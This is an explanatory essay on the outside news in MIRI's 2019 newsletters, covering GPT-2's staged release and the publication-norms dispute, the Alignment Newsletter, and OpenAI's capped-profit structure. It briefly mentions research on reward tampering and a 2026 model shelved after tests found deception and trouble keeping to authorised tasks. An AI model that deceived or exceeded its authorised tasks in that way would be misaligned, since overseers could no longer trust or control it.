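# The outside news in MIRI's 2019 newsletters: GPT-2, Human Compatible and new institutions

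## What the newsletter reported in 2019 and how it worked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit. In 2019 it did mathematical and computer-science research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2019) said it wanted to learn how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals. Such systems are usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Rob Bensinger wrote MIRI's monthly newsletter for supporters. Eleven of the twelve issues in 2019 ended with a section called "News and links", which covered developments outside the institute.

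In 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2 and at first held back the full version. GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which allowed it to generate writing. OpenAI also set up a company that could take investors' money. A think tank on security and technology opened in Washington, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a book on keeping AI under human control.

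### The form of an issue

An issue began with MIRI's own news, such as its researchers' new posts and papers, its grants and the deadline for its summer programme, followed by a bulleted list of outside news. MIRI's *January 2019 Newsletter* (2019) is one of the barest examples. After a note that 348 donors had given just over $950,000 in the December fundraiser, Bensinger listed three outside entries without giving an opinion on any of them. One links to an image generator from the chip maker NVIDIA, another to an OpenAI method for predicting how far neural network training can run in parallel, and the last to a Vox article on AI as a threat to humanity, along with a Gizmodo piece.

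Most entries through the year gave only a name, a linked title and perhaps a quoted sentence. Criticism was very rare, and when Bensinger did give an opinion, he mostly told readers what was worth their time without saying whether its author was right. In August MIRI called the month's posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish informal work, "very good", and linked to posts by seven authors. In November MIRI recommended a legal scholar's article on publication norms as "a good review of the issue".

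Forum posts of this kind took up much of "News and links", so the section was at least as much a reading list as a news page, and it could be slow to report news. OpenAI announced its new company in March. In April MIRI linked to three posts by one forum author, Wei Dai, and to a webcomic about AI risk, but did not mention the company. MIRI's *May 2019 Newsletter* (2019) linked to two of OpenAI's founders discussing its status as a "hybrid of a for-profit and nonprofit".

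Bensinger sometimes listed outside news under MIRI's own updates instead of under "News and links". The July issue did this with a student's attempt to replicate GPT-2, and the August issue did it with a jump in scores on a language test.

In December Bensinger dropped the section. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) instead carried a few comments by MIRI researchers on recent safety write-ups, kept anonymous so that nobody would take them for official positions. Bensinger warned that they were not "anything remotely like a consensus take". The comments are short but contain more argument than most of the year's entries. One researcher liked the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's idea of "microscope AI", in which people study a trained model to learn what it has learned, without having it act in the world. Another comment relayed Matthew Barnett's worry that a flawed tool for looking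 inside a model could do more harm than good, and his suggestion that training supervisors directly to catch deception might work better.

The table gives the main outside items of each issue. An asterisk marks an item that Bensinger placed under MIRI's updates.

| Issue (2019) | AI systems and companies | Safety research, policy and books |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | NVIDIA's image generator; OpenAI on how training scales | Vox and Gizmodo on AI risk |
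| February | | Eric Drexler's book-length proposal *Reframing Superintelligence*; Alex Turner on penalising a system's side effects |
| March | OpenAI's GPT-2, with only a small version released | $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) |
| April | | DeepMind's safety team and Turner on avoiding side effects; Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI on safety through debate between AI systems |
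| 10 May | OpenAI's "hybrid" status | Helen Toner on misconceptions about China and AI; Rohin Shah on a year of the Alignment Newsletter |
| June | OpenAI's plan to publish GPT-2 in stages | Jade Leung's argument that private laboratories are best placed to lead on AI governance |
| July | Connor Leahy's unreleased GPT-2 replication* | Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You**; an AI reading list from DeepMind |
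| August | Winograd scores*; the poker program Pluribus; Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI | OpenAI's paper on cooperation between developers |
| September | OpenAI on testing robustness against unforeseen attacks | DeepMind researchers on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the source of its own reward |
| October | OpenAI's follow-up report on GPT-2; a larger model of the same kind from NVIDIA | An online debate between Yann LeCun, Russell and others on whether AI would seek power |
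| November | Patrick LaVictoire on the game-playing program AlphaStar | Russell's *Human Compatible*; Rebecca Crootof on publication norms; Jacob Steinhardt's overview of alignment research |
| 5 December | OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of training environments with safety constraints* | Anonymous comments by MIRI researchers |

### The Alignment Newsletter

Bensinger referred readers to Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter to learn what a paper had found and whether to believe it. In July MIRI called the newsletter "consistently excellent". Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Someone at a CHAI seminar had suggested that members take turns gathering new papers for one another. Shah was already doing this for himself and volunteered to do it for everyone. He tried the format out on colleagues for a little under two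 months, then sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018.

Unlike MIRI's monthly list, the weekly issues gave a summary of each important paper, often full enough to stand in for the paper, followed by a separate paragraph of opinion under the name of the person who held it. Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because people write papers about ideas they already think important, and readers gain from hearing someone who didn't do the work. But he kept strong criticism of particular pieces of research out of the newsletter. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, and a script built the email from it. Shah told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet who incidentally mailed out a list of changes every week. He used the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a week, for literature reviews and for finding papers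 he half remembered.

On 19 April, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced Shah's retrospective on the newsletter's first year. The newsletter had 889 subscribers on 5 April. Just over half of them, or roughly 450 people, typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15% clicked on something. These figures exclude people who read it on the Alignment Forum, the discussion site LessWrong or Twitter.

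That was more readers than Shah could account for, since he estimated that the whole field, technical and policy researchers together, had 100 to 200 people. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and he couldn't easily find another five. Four belonged to the community concerned with such risks, and two more were AI researchers sympathetic to it. The rest were students, people at AI startups and people with a general interest. The sample is small, but it suggests that a newsletter full of unexplained jargon was reaching people well outside its intended audience. Shah was surprised that these people found it useful.

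Each issue took about 15 hours of Shah's time, plus another two to five hours from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had joined as contributors. Over the year Shah had put in 700 to 800 hours. He estimated that he would have spent about half of that reading and summarising papers anyway, so the newsletter added 300 to 400 hours to his work.

He was much less sure of the newsletter's value. He hoped mainly that it would help researchers follow a wider range of work than they otherwise could, but he conceded that it might not be doing this at all. He got a comment on its content perhaps once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague. The lack of comments could mean that he was right about most things, or that he was telling people what they already believed. He wrote that the newsletter would not have been worth his time if it had only raised his reputation. His best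 guess was that it was worth writing, mainly because people in the field kept thanking him, but he saw a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood its value better.

Shah also worried a little that if nearly everyone in a small field reads the same digest, they may all adopt a belief because it appeared there, then grow more confident when they see that everyone else holds it too. He doubted that any single idea would stick among so many. He thought the most likely exception was a theme he kept returning to, his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so Bensinger was warmly recommending a newsletter whose editor rejected much of the picture of AI risk on which Yudkowsky had built the institute. This counts in favour of Bensinger's selection of links.

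Shah doubted in 2019 that he could keep up with the growing volume of research, and would commit only three months ahead. The latest episode of the Alignment Newsletter podcast, number 173, dates from July 2022. MIRI's newsletter stopped the same month and returned in April 2024. Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and now put public communication and policy first.

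### GPT-2 in the two newsletters

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. ACM SIGAI (2019), the artificial intelligence group of the main American computing society, quoted OpenAI's claim that the model could do some reading comprehension, translation and summarising "all without task-specific training". MIRI's newsletter also covered the announcement, though the two newsletters had little in common.

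In March, Bensinger described GPT-2 itself in one sentence, reporting that it "shows meaningful progress on a wide variety of language tasks". He then quoted OpenAI at length on why it was withholding the full model, the dataset and the training code. The next entry linked to an article in The Verge that discussed OpenAI's decision together with MIRI's own policy on disclosing research, and to comments by Jeremy Howard, John Seymour and Ryan Lowe. Readers had to follow the links to learn how the model worked or how good it was.

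Shah began by describing GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from a very large collection of web pages. The pages were gathered by following links from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from users. GPT-2 set a new record on seven of eight language-modelling tests without having trained on the data that came with them. It could also do tasks it hadn't been trained for. For example, when "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") follows an article, the most probable continuation is a summary, so the model writes one. Shah also noted that OpenAI had picked some of the best samples to show, and that GPT-2 performed far worse than specialised systems on tasks such as summarising.

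He then explained the reasoning behind the project. A generally capable system probably has to learn a great many tasks, perhaps hundreds of thousands, which is too many to assemble by hand. Predicting the next word avoids this problem, because a program can't predict varied text well without picking up some skill at answering questions, summarising and translating. The hard part is then finding varied enough text.

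Shah found the results impressive and was surprised that they had taken only about ten times more data and a model about ten times larger. He took this as strong support for the hypothesis that enough computing power and varied data, without hand-labelled examples, could lead to generally capable AI. He also took it as some evidence that machines would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person by conversation, before anyone built general AI. He wrote that the release was controversial and that he hadn't followed the argument closely enough to summarise it.

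Shah's newsletter entry covered the science, and it was a better guide to where AI was heading than Bensinger's, which covered the dispute. After OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3, Shah went further and called the idea that capability comes with scale "easily the most important hypothesis relevant to AI forecasting". Bensinger had picked out the question that would occupy people for the rest of 2019, and he returned to it in June, July and October.

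### Two measures of progress

Bensinger reported few test results, but in August MIRI checked an old forecast against new scores. The test used Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a person resolves by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. Guessing gets about half of them right because there are two candidates. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for AGI*, which warns against expecting a clear signal before AGI arrives, had reported that in January 2017 a researcher expected scores to stay below 80 or 90% for another two years.

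The prediction came true, but only by about six months. Two and a half years after it was made, teams from Microsoft, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google Brain, and from Facebook had reached scores of 89.0 and 90.4. The remark was therefore misleading to anyone who took it to mean that the problem was a long way from solved. This is only one forecast, however, and Yudkowsky had not chosen it at random.

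The November entry on AlphaStar suggested the opposite. AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players build and command armies in real time without seeing everything the opponent does. It had beaten two professionals in December 2018, the first AI to do so, as Rick Korzekwa recounted for AI Impacts (2019), a project that studies AI progress. It was harder to judge AlphaStar's ability from these wins, because DeepMind had trained five separate agents and used a different one in each game of a match. The human player didn't know this, so he couldn't use what he learned about one opponent against the next.

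In his post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL Progress, Not for AGI Progress*, Patrick LaVictoire granted that AlphaStar was an advance in reinforcement learning (RL), the training of a program by trial and reward, but denied that it was much of a step towards general intelligence. In November MIRI said that the post raised "some important questions about how capable today's state-of-the-art systems are", but did not discuss them. Language models have since made the Winograd test trivial, and by 2026 the systems closest to general ability had developed from text prediction, with reinforcement learning added.

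## GPT-2 and the dispute over withholding a model

OpenAI made GPT-2 by enlarging its earlier model, GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Without special training, GPT-2 scored 70.7% on Winograd schemas, where the previous record was 63.7% and people score above 92%. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it raised the record from 59.2% to 63.2%.

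GPT-2's writing impressed people outside the field more than its scores did. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a mostly coherent nine-paragraph news story. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

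When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with that model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the trained parameter values needed to run it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

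### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI described its plan as staged release. It would publish a family of models one at a time, smallest first, and study how people used each before publishing the next.

| Date (2019) | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Research paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes of model; a simple detector |
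| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far; a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report; a stronger detector |

OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters, and older articles use those figures. Its notes, copied on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explain that it had miscounted. The November date comes from Synced (2019), a technology news site.

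In June MIRI also quoted OpenAI's name for a second mechanism, "partnership-based sharing", in which OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to models it had not yet published. According to OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement to receive the model, used a secure connection to draw samples from it, or did both. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The universities of Texas and Oregon worked on detection and bias. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and each extra partner made a leak more likely.

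### The case for waiting

According to Packt Hub, John Seymour, one of the three commentators MIRI linked to in March, had worked with Philip Tully on a neural network that learned to write phishing tweets aimed at particular people, which they presented in 2016. GPT-2 could therefore make an existing technique better and cheaper.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, argued in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the low cost of machine-written text matters. He acknowledged that governments already recruit thousands of people to write slanted comments, but said a program that wrote as well as a person would let groups with less money do the same and let states do far more of it. He thought the quantity of comments has an effect because people give weight to a view when many others around them seem to hold it, even if the view makes no sense.

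Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, drew an analogy with computer security. People who find a software flaw are expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and an attack that comes without such warning is called a zero-day. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) did not want AI researchers to treat zero-days as acceptable. He guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to copy the model, so people would have at least that long to prepare.

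The comparison with software is weak because a software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet, closing the hole completely. There is no such fix for readers' willingness to believe a false story. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) concluded in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication often favours defenders in software, but that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work. MIRI quoted the paper at length in February 2020. This complicates Howard's argument, since a delay meant to last until a fix arrives has no obvious end if no fix is coming.

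OpenAI's remaining reason was to set a precedent. It expected AI researchers to need publication norms eventually and wanted a real case to practise on. Lowe agreed, and proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors. The precedent argument would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless, so most of the objections below don't apply to it.

### The objections

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, an online AI magazine, thought there was little evidence of danger. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had picked the unicorn prompt as well as the best output, and that nonsense is easy to miss in a story about talking unicorns. Even so, the story gives the animals a single "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. He found no sample that a malicious person could use as it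 stood. But he had first linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and he conceded in a correction that the right ones were much closer to those OpenAI had showcased. Lowe, who in late 2016 had searched his own dialogue system's output for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, was more impressed.

Zhang also argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against this sort of technology. Society has lived with Photoshop for thirty years, and knowing about it protects people from faked photographs, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. On this view, OpenAI should have publicised the model's abilities as widely as possible. The argument works better for a single striking fake than for the flood of ordinary comments that worried Lowe, because a sceptical reader still can't tell which of those a machine wrote. Zhang did accept a small delay before publishing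 the code of an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date. OpenAI never did, though it released the full model within nine months.

Howard objected that others could build their own model. Training the earlier GPT had taken a month on eight graphics processors. A model ten times larger would need eighty, which would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or $100,000 after trial and error. A foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while the volunteers and small groups who might build defences could not. OpenAI replied that it knew others could reproduce the model and only hoped to limit how many did so at first. Howard thought releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave fewer defences, and he wrote that he did not know which was right.

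Critics also worried about the effect on research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and that a wave of new research had already followed. It feared that a respected laboratory's unilateral decision would endanger the openness that had made this research possible. Zhang added that outsiders need the code to check extraordinary claims. Partnership-based sharing only partly addressed these concerns, because it reached just four institutions.

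Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Lowe took this seriously. OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2, and as it was still a nonprofit, attention probably helped it raise donations. He said outsiders had to take OpenAI's motives on trust, which he found easy because he knew many of the people. His better reply was that the questions deserved an answer even if OpenAI had raised them out of greed. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still described researchers as divided over whether it was a smart precaution or a stunt.

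### Connor Leahy and the other replications

The replication argument was soon tested. On 6 June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced in a long essay that he had copied the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had trained the model for about a week on hardware that Google lent him through a programme for researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described the machine as more powerful than OpenAI's. He estimated that he had spent €600 to €800 and about 200 hours on the work.

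Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour. He liked them and learned more about the possible dangers, but he still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him with an argument about precedent. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, including those that prove mistaken. If a laboratory gets only ridicule for delaying a release, the next one will rush its own. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release the model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post named after his announcement, quotes it at length and records that he still stood by most of his original essay.

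By then he also knew that his copy was poor. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) compared the two models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-2 scored 8.63 on LAMBADA and his model scored 109.47. On a standard set of newspaper text, the scores were 36.51 and 202.29. Leahy had mixed training data with test data in his first evaluation, and he now doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had published. He agreed with a commenter that his decision was mostly symbolic. In July MIRI reported that its staff and OpenAI's had helped talk him out of the release, and that the replication had failed. The episode is decent evidence that the argument from precedent can persuade someone who rejects the case about GPT-2 itself, but no evidence that a person with something valuable to give up would show the same restraint.

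It held among researchers generally for about ten more weeks. In August two master's students at Brown University released a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported results close to OpenAI's on most tests, although the two students had not worked with language models before. They valued the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate before he allowed for trial and error. They reasoned that anyone interested could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text.

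According to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several held back, including Hugging Face and the makers of GROVER, a model for generating and detecting fake news, who both kept their largest models private for a time. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. In October MIRI reported that this model did slightly better than GPT-2 on one test and slightly worse on another, and that NVIDIA had shared its code but not the weights. OpenAI's example clearly influenced some laboratories but could not bind all of them. Withholding the full model gained roughly six months, somewhat more than Howard had expected.

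### What OpenAI learned while it waited

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain surveyed people on whether they believed GPT-2's text. At first they had a person choose the best outputs, as a propagandist would. In one group of readers, 72% found the machine's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August and wrote in the same announcement that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

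In October Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. They used 300 stories from each of three models, all continuing the first sentence of an article about a North Korean cargo ship. A script stripped out stray advertisements, but the stories were otherwise unedited. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

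| Model | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though more of the largest model's stories got top marks. Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the logic, and some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story. People often noticed errors and explained them away. This counts against Zhang's hope that awareness would protect the public, at least in 2019, when few people had seen such a system. The survey used a single news event, so it is weak evidence about other subjects.

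OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to publish the last one. The reasoning is sound within limits, but it shows a weakness in releasing by stages. If a laboratory compares each model only with the one before, it can reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps. The biggest jump in this survey was from 355 to 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model before Kreps and McCain measured that jump.

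The results on detecting machine-written text were less reassuring. Solaiman and colleagues first built a simple classifier that looked at which words and pairs of words a text used. When the models wrote without restrictions on their choice of words, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built on a different language model called RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time on the full GPT-2. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, because most text online is written by people. If one post in a hundred came from a machine, a detector that was right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about five human-written posts for every machine-written one it caught.

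These results also bear on the claim that defenders need the model itself. GROVER's developers had found that a generator was the best detector of its own output, and argued for release on that ground. But OpenAI's best detector was not a text generator and needed only samples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published samples in May without the weights. Samples alone, however, would not have shown what the Middlebury researchers found when they trained GPT-2 further, which required the weights. After training on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, the model began to produce consistent propaganda that GROVER mostly failed to catch.

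To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, a small number of explicit plans, and no sign that anyone had written the code. The talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe skilled criminals or governments this way, and those were the users Howard had feared most. The monitoring is therefore good evidence that amateurs did not rush to abuse the smaller models, but it shows almost nothing about other users.

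Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that GPT-2 had predictably not led to major misuse, and he accepted that this was consistent with the charge of hype. He was still glad that people had begun to think about publication norms before dangerous models existed, and found it plausible that OpenAI had been thinking the same.

### Other rules for withholding

MIRI had a stake in this dispute because its own policy was stricter. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided there was a particular reason to publish them. He wanted researchers to follow ideas without first asking whether each was safe to share, and he worried that some results might speed up the arrival of AGI. Outsiders could debate OpenAI's decision because OpenAI described what it was holding back, but MIRI's rule gave them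 much less to examine, so they could hardly judge whether its caution was justified.

The poker program Pluribus beat professionals after training that cost $144 in computing. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook kept the code private. MIRI quoted their reasoning in August: because people play poker for money, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits". This was a simpler case than GPT-2 because it was obvious who could be harmed and how, while people disagreed about both for GPT-2.

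In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, which MIRI recommended in November, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) listed ten factors to weigh when deciding whether to withhold research. They included who might suffer, how likely and lasting the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the world would lose if the research stayed private. She thought OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias and should have considered a wider range of harms, including accidents. She also asked who should decide, since a research team judging its own work has an interest in the answer.

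Crootof took the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity more seriously than most of its defenders did. She recognised that a laboratory could cite safety to protect a commercial secret, and proposed that it disclose what the system can do and why it is withholding it, so that others can criticise a bad excuse. She also warned that nobody would publish anything if laboratories always withheld their work because they could publish it later but never take it back.

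### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

The particular worry about GPT-2 looks weaker in hindsight. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for around $20. That year Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision and remarked that a person can be right about what is coming but is unlikely to get the timing right.

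OpenAI released no more language models with open weights until August 2025, when it published two called gpt-oss. Before releasing them, its researchers trained the larger one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This test answers Zhang's complaint about thin evidence much better than a few selected samples do. It also takes account of the Middlebury result, because it examines how harmful a model can become after someone else has altered it.

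In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out the next month. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The fear was of what the model itself might do, rather than of how people would use it, as in 2019. The case fits the argument that persuaded Leahy, that laboratories should get used to delaying a release when they have doubts. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standards, so Crootof's question about who decides remains open.

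The cryptographic findings of December 2026 come closest to the security cases that Howard had in mind. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. This time a defence exists, because the weaknesses do not affect newer standards, so a delay has a clear purpose and a possible end. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, which gives outsiders some protection against the false pretexts that worried Crootof. The old objection about replication applies again, and more strongly, because two companies found such weaknesses independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), in *In the age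 of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

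## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the founding of CSET

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after it withheld the full GPT-2, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company called OpenAI LP. OpenAI had been a nonprofit since 2015, when its founders said they wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new company, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company, could take investors' money and give employees a stake, but it limited the returns to both groups.

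### How the cap worked

OpenAI (2019) gave the cost of computing as its main reason for creating the capped-profit company. The most striking AI systems also used the most computing power, so OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than planned and expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Donations were unlikely to cover that. According to Kahn (2019), Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his commitment when he left the board in early 2018. Many of OpenAI's corporate rivals also belonged to companies with cloud businesses, so they didn't pay market rates for servers.

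First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment earned $1.5 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower ones. It also capped employees' returns.

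The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The Charter included a promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. A big purple box at the start of the paperwork stated this condition.

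OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a stake in the company at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. The board then had five outsiders and three employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the outsiders was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the company.

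OpenAI had written these rules itself, and it warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

### The objections of 2019

TechCrunch reported complaints that a cap of 100 times made the company "limited" in name only, and suggested that 10 or 20 times might have served as well. OpenAI answered that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would ever owe its investors and staff, so most of the money would still go to the nonprofit. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, added on Reddit that nobody could stay at the forefront of AI research without a massive increase in computing. That is a reason to raise money, but it doesn't explain why the cap had to be so high.

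OpenAI's growth has since made the cap look less absurd. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was worth $852 billion by June 2026. Ignoring dilution from later share sales, a 100-times cap would by then have limited the returns of anyone who invested at a valuation below about $8.5 billion. The critics had better grounds for doubting that the cap would last.

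Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, wrote about that worry the day after the announcement but didn't publish it until a year later. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards profit after it had restructured once. The cap could rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, and the directors with stakes might use their wealth to take control of the board's decisions. He was relaying other people's fears, and his own reaction was lukewarm acceptance.

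Irpan thought the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing. People who thought AGI was a serious possibility in the near term mostly found the capped-profit company reasonable, because they believed OpenAI needed the money to have any influence. Critics already understood this argument, so explaining it to them again was useless. They doubted that OpenAI itself believed it, and many had already doubted its sincerity over GPT-2.

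He expected that if AGI came soon, OpenAI would have needed the money, and if it didn't, some investors would lose their bet and the world would get some interesting research. He did not consider that OpenAI might become enormously valuable by selling products before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived, which is the situation in which the caps came under pressure.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

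In March OpenAI said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to put off working out how to make a return until it had created safe AGI. In July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and made Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. OpenAI also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as its preferred platform, so some of the money was likely to go back to Microsoft.

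Kahn asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, whether this contradicted the company's founding philosophy, and Brockman said it did not. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. His answer is fair about the contract but less convincing about incentives, because a laboratory that depends on one partner for computing and money will find that partner hard to refuse.

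Brockman described Microsoft's stake as "significant but not majority". Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, so outsiders couldn't check whether later caps were falling as OpenAI had said they would. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, thought that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were forming a nonprofit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves.

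### How the caps ended

The caps fell for a while. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap would double in just under four years, and a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 1,000 times in about thirteen.

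The nonprofit's control had its hardest test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal power that OpenAI had described in 2019, but it couldn't keep Altman out when the staff and the largest investor opposed its decision.

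In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that power. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social purpose against profit, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity with a large shareholding. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), the plans drew sharp public criticism and calls for the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They could do so because they supervise charities. In May 2025 OpenAI reversed course, and CTech quoted Altman's assurance that the nonprofit would keep control of the company.

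After a review of more than a year, the Delaware Department of Justice announced on 28 October 2025 that it would not object to the revised plan (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*), and OpenAI completed the change the same day. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general had obtained. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three arrangements, and the table below gives the main points.

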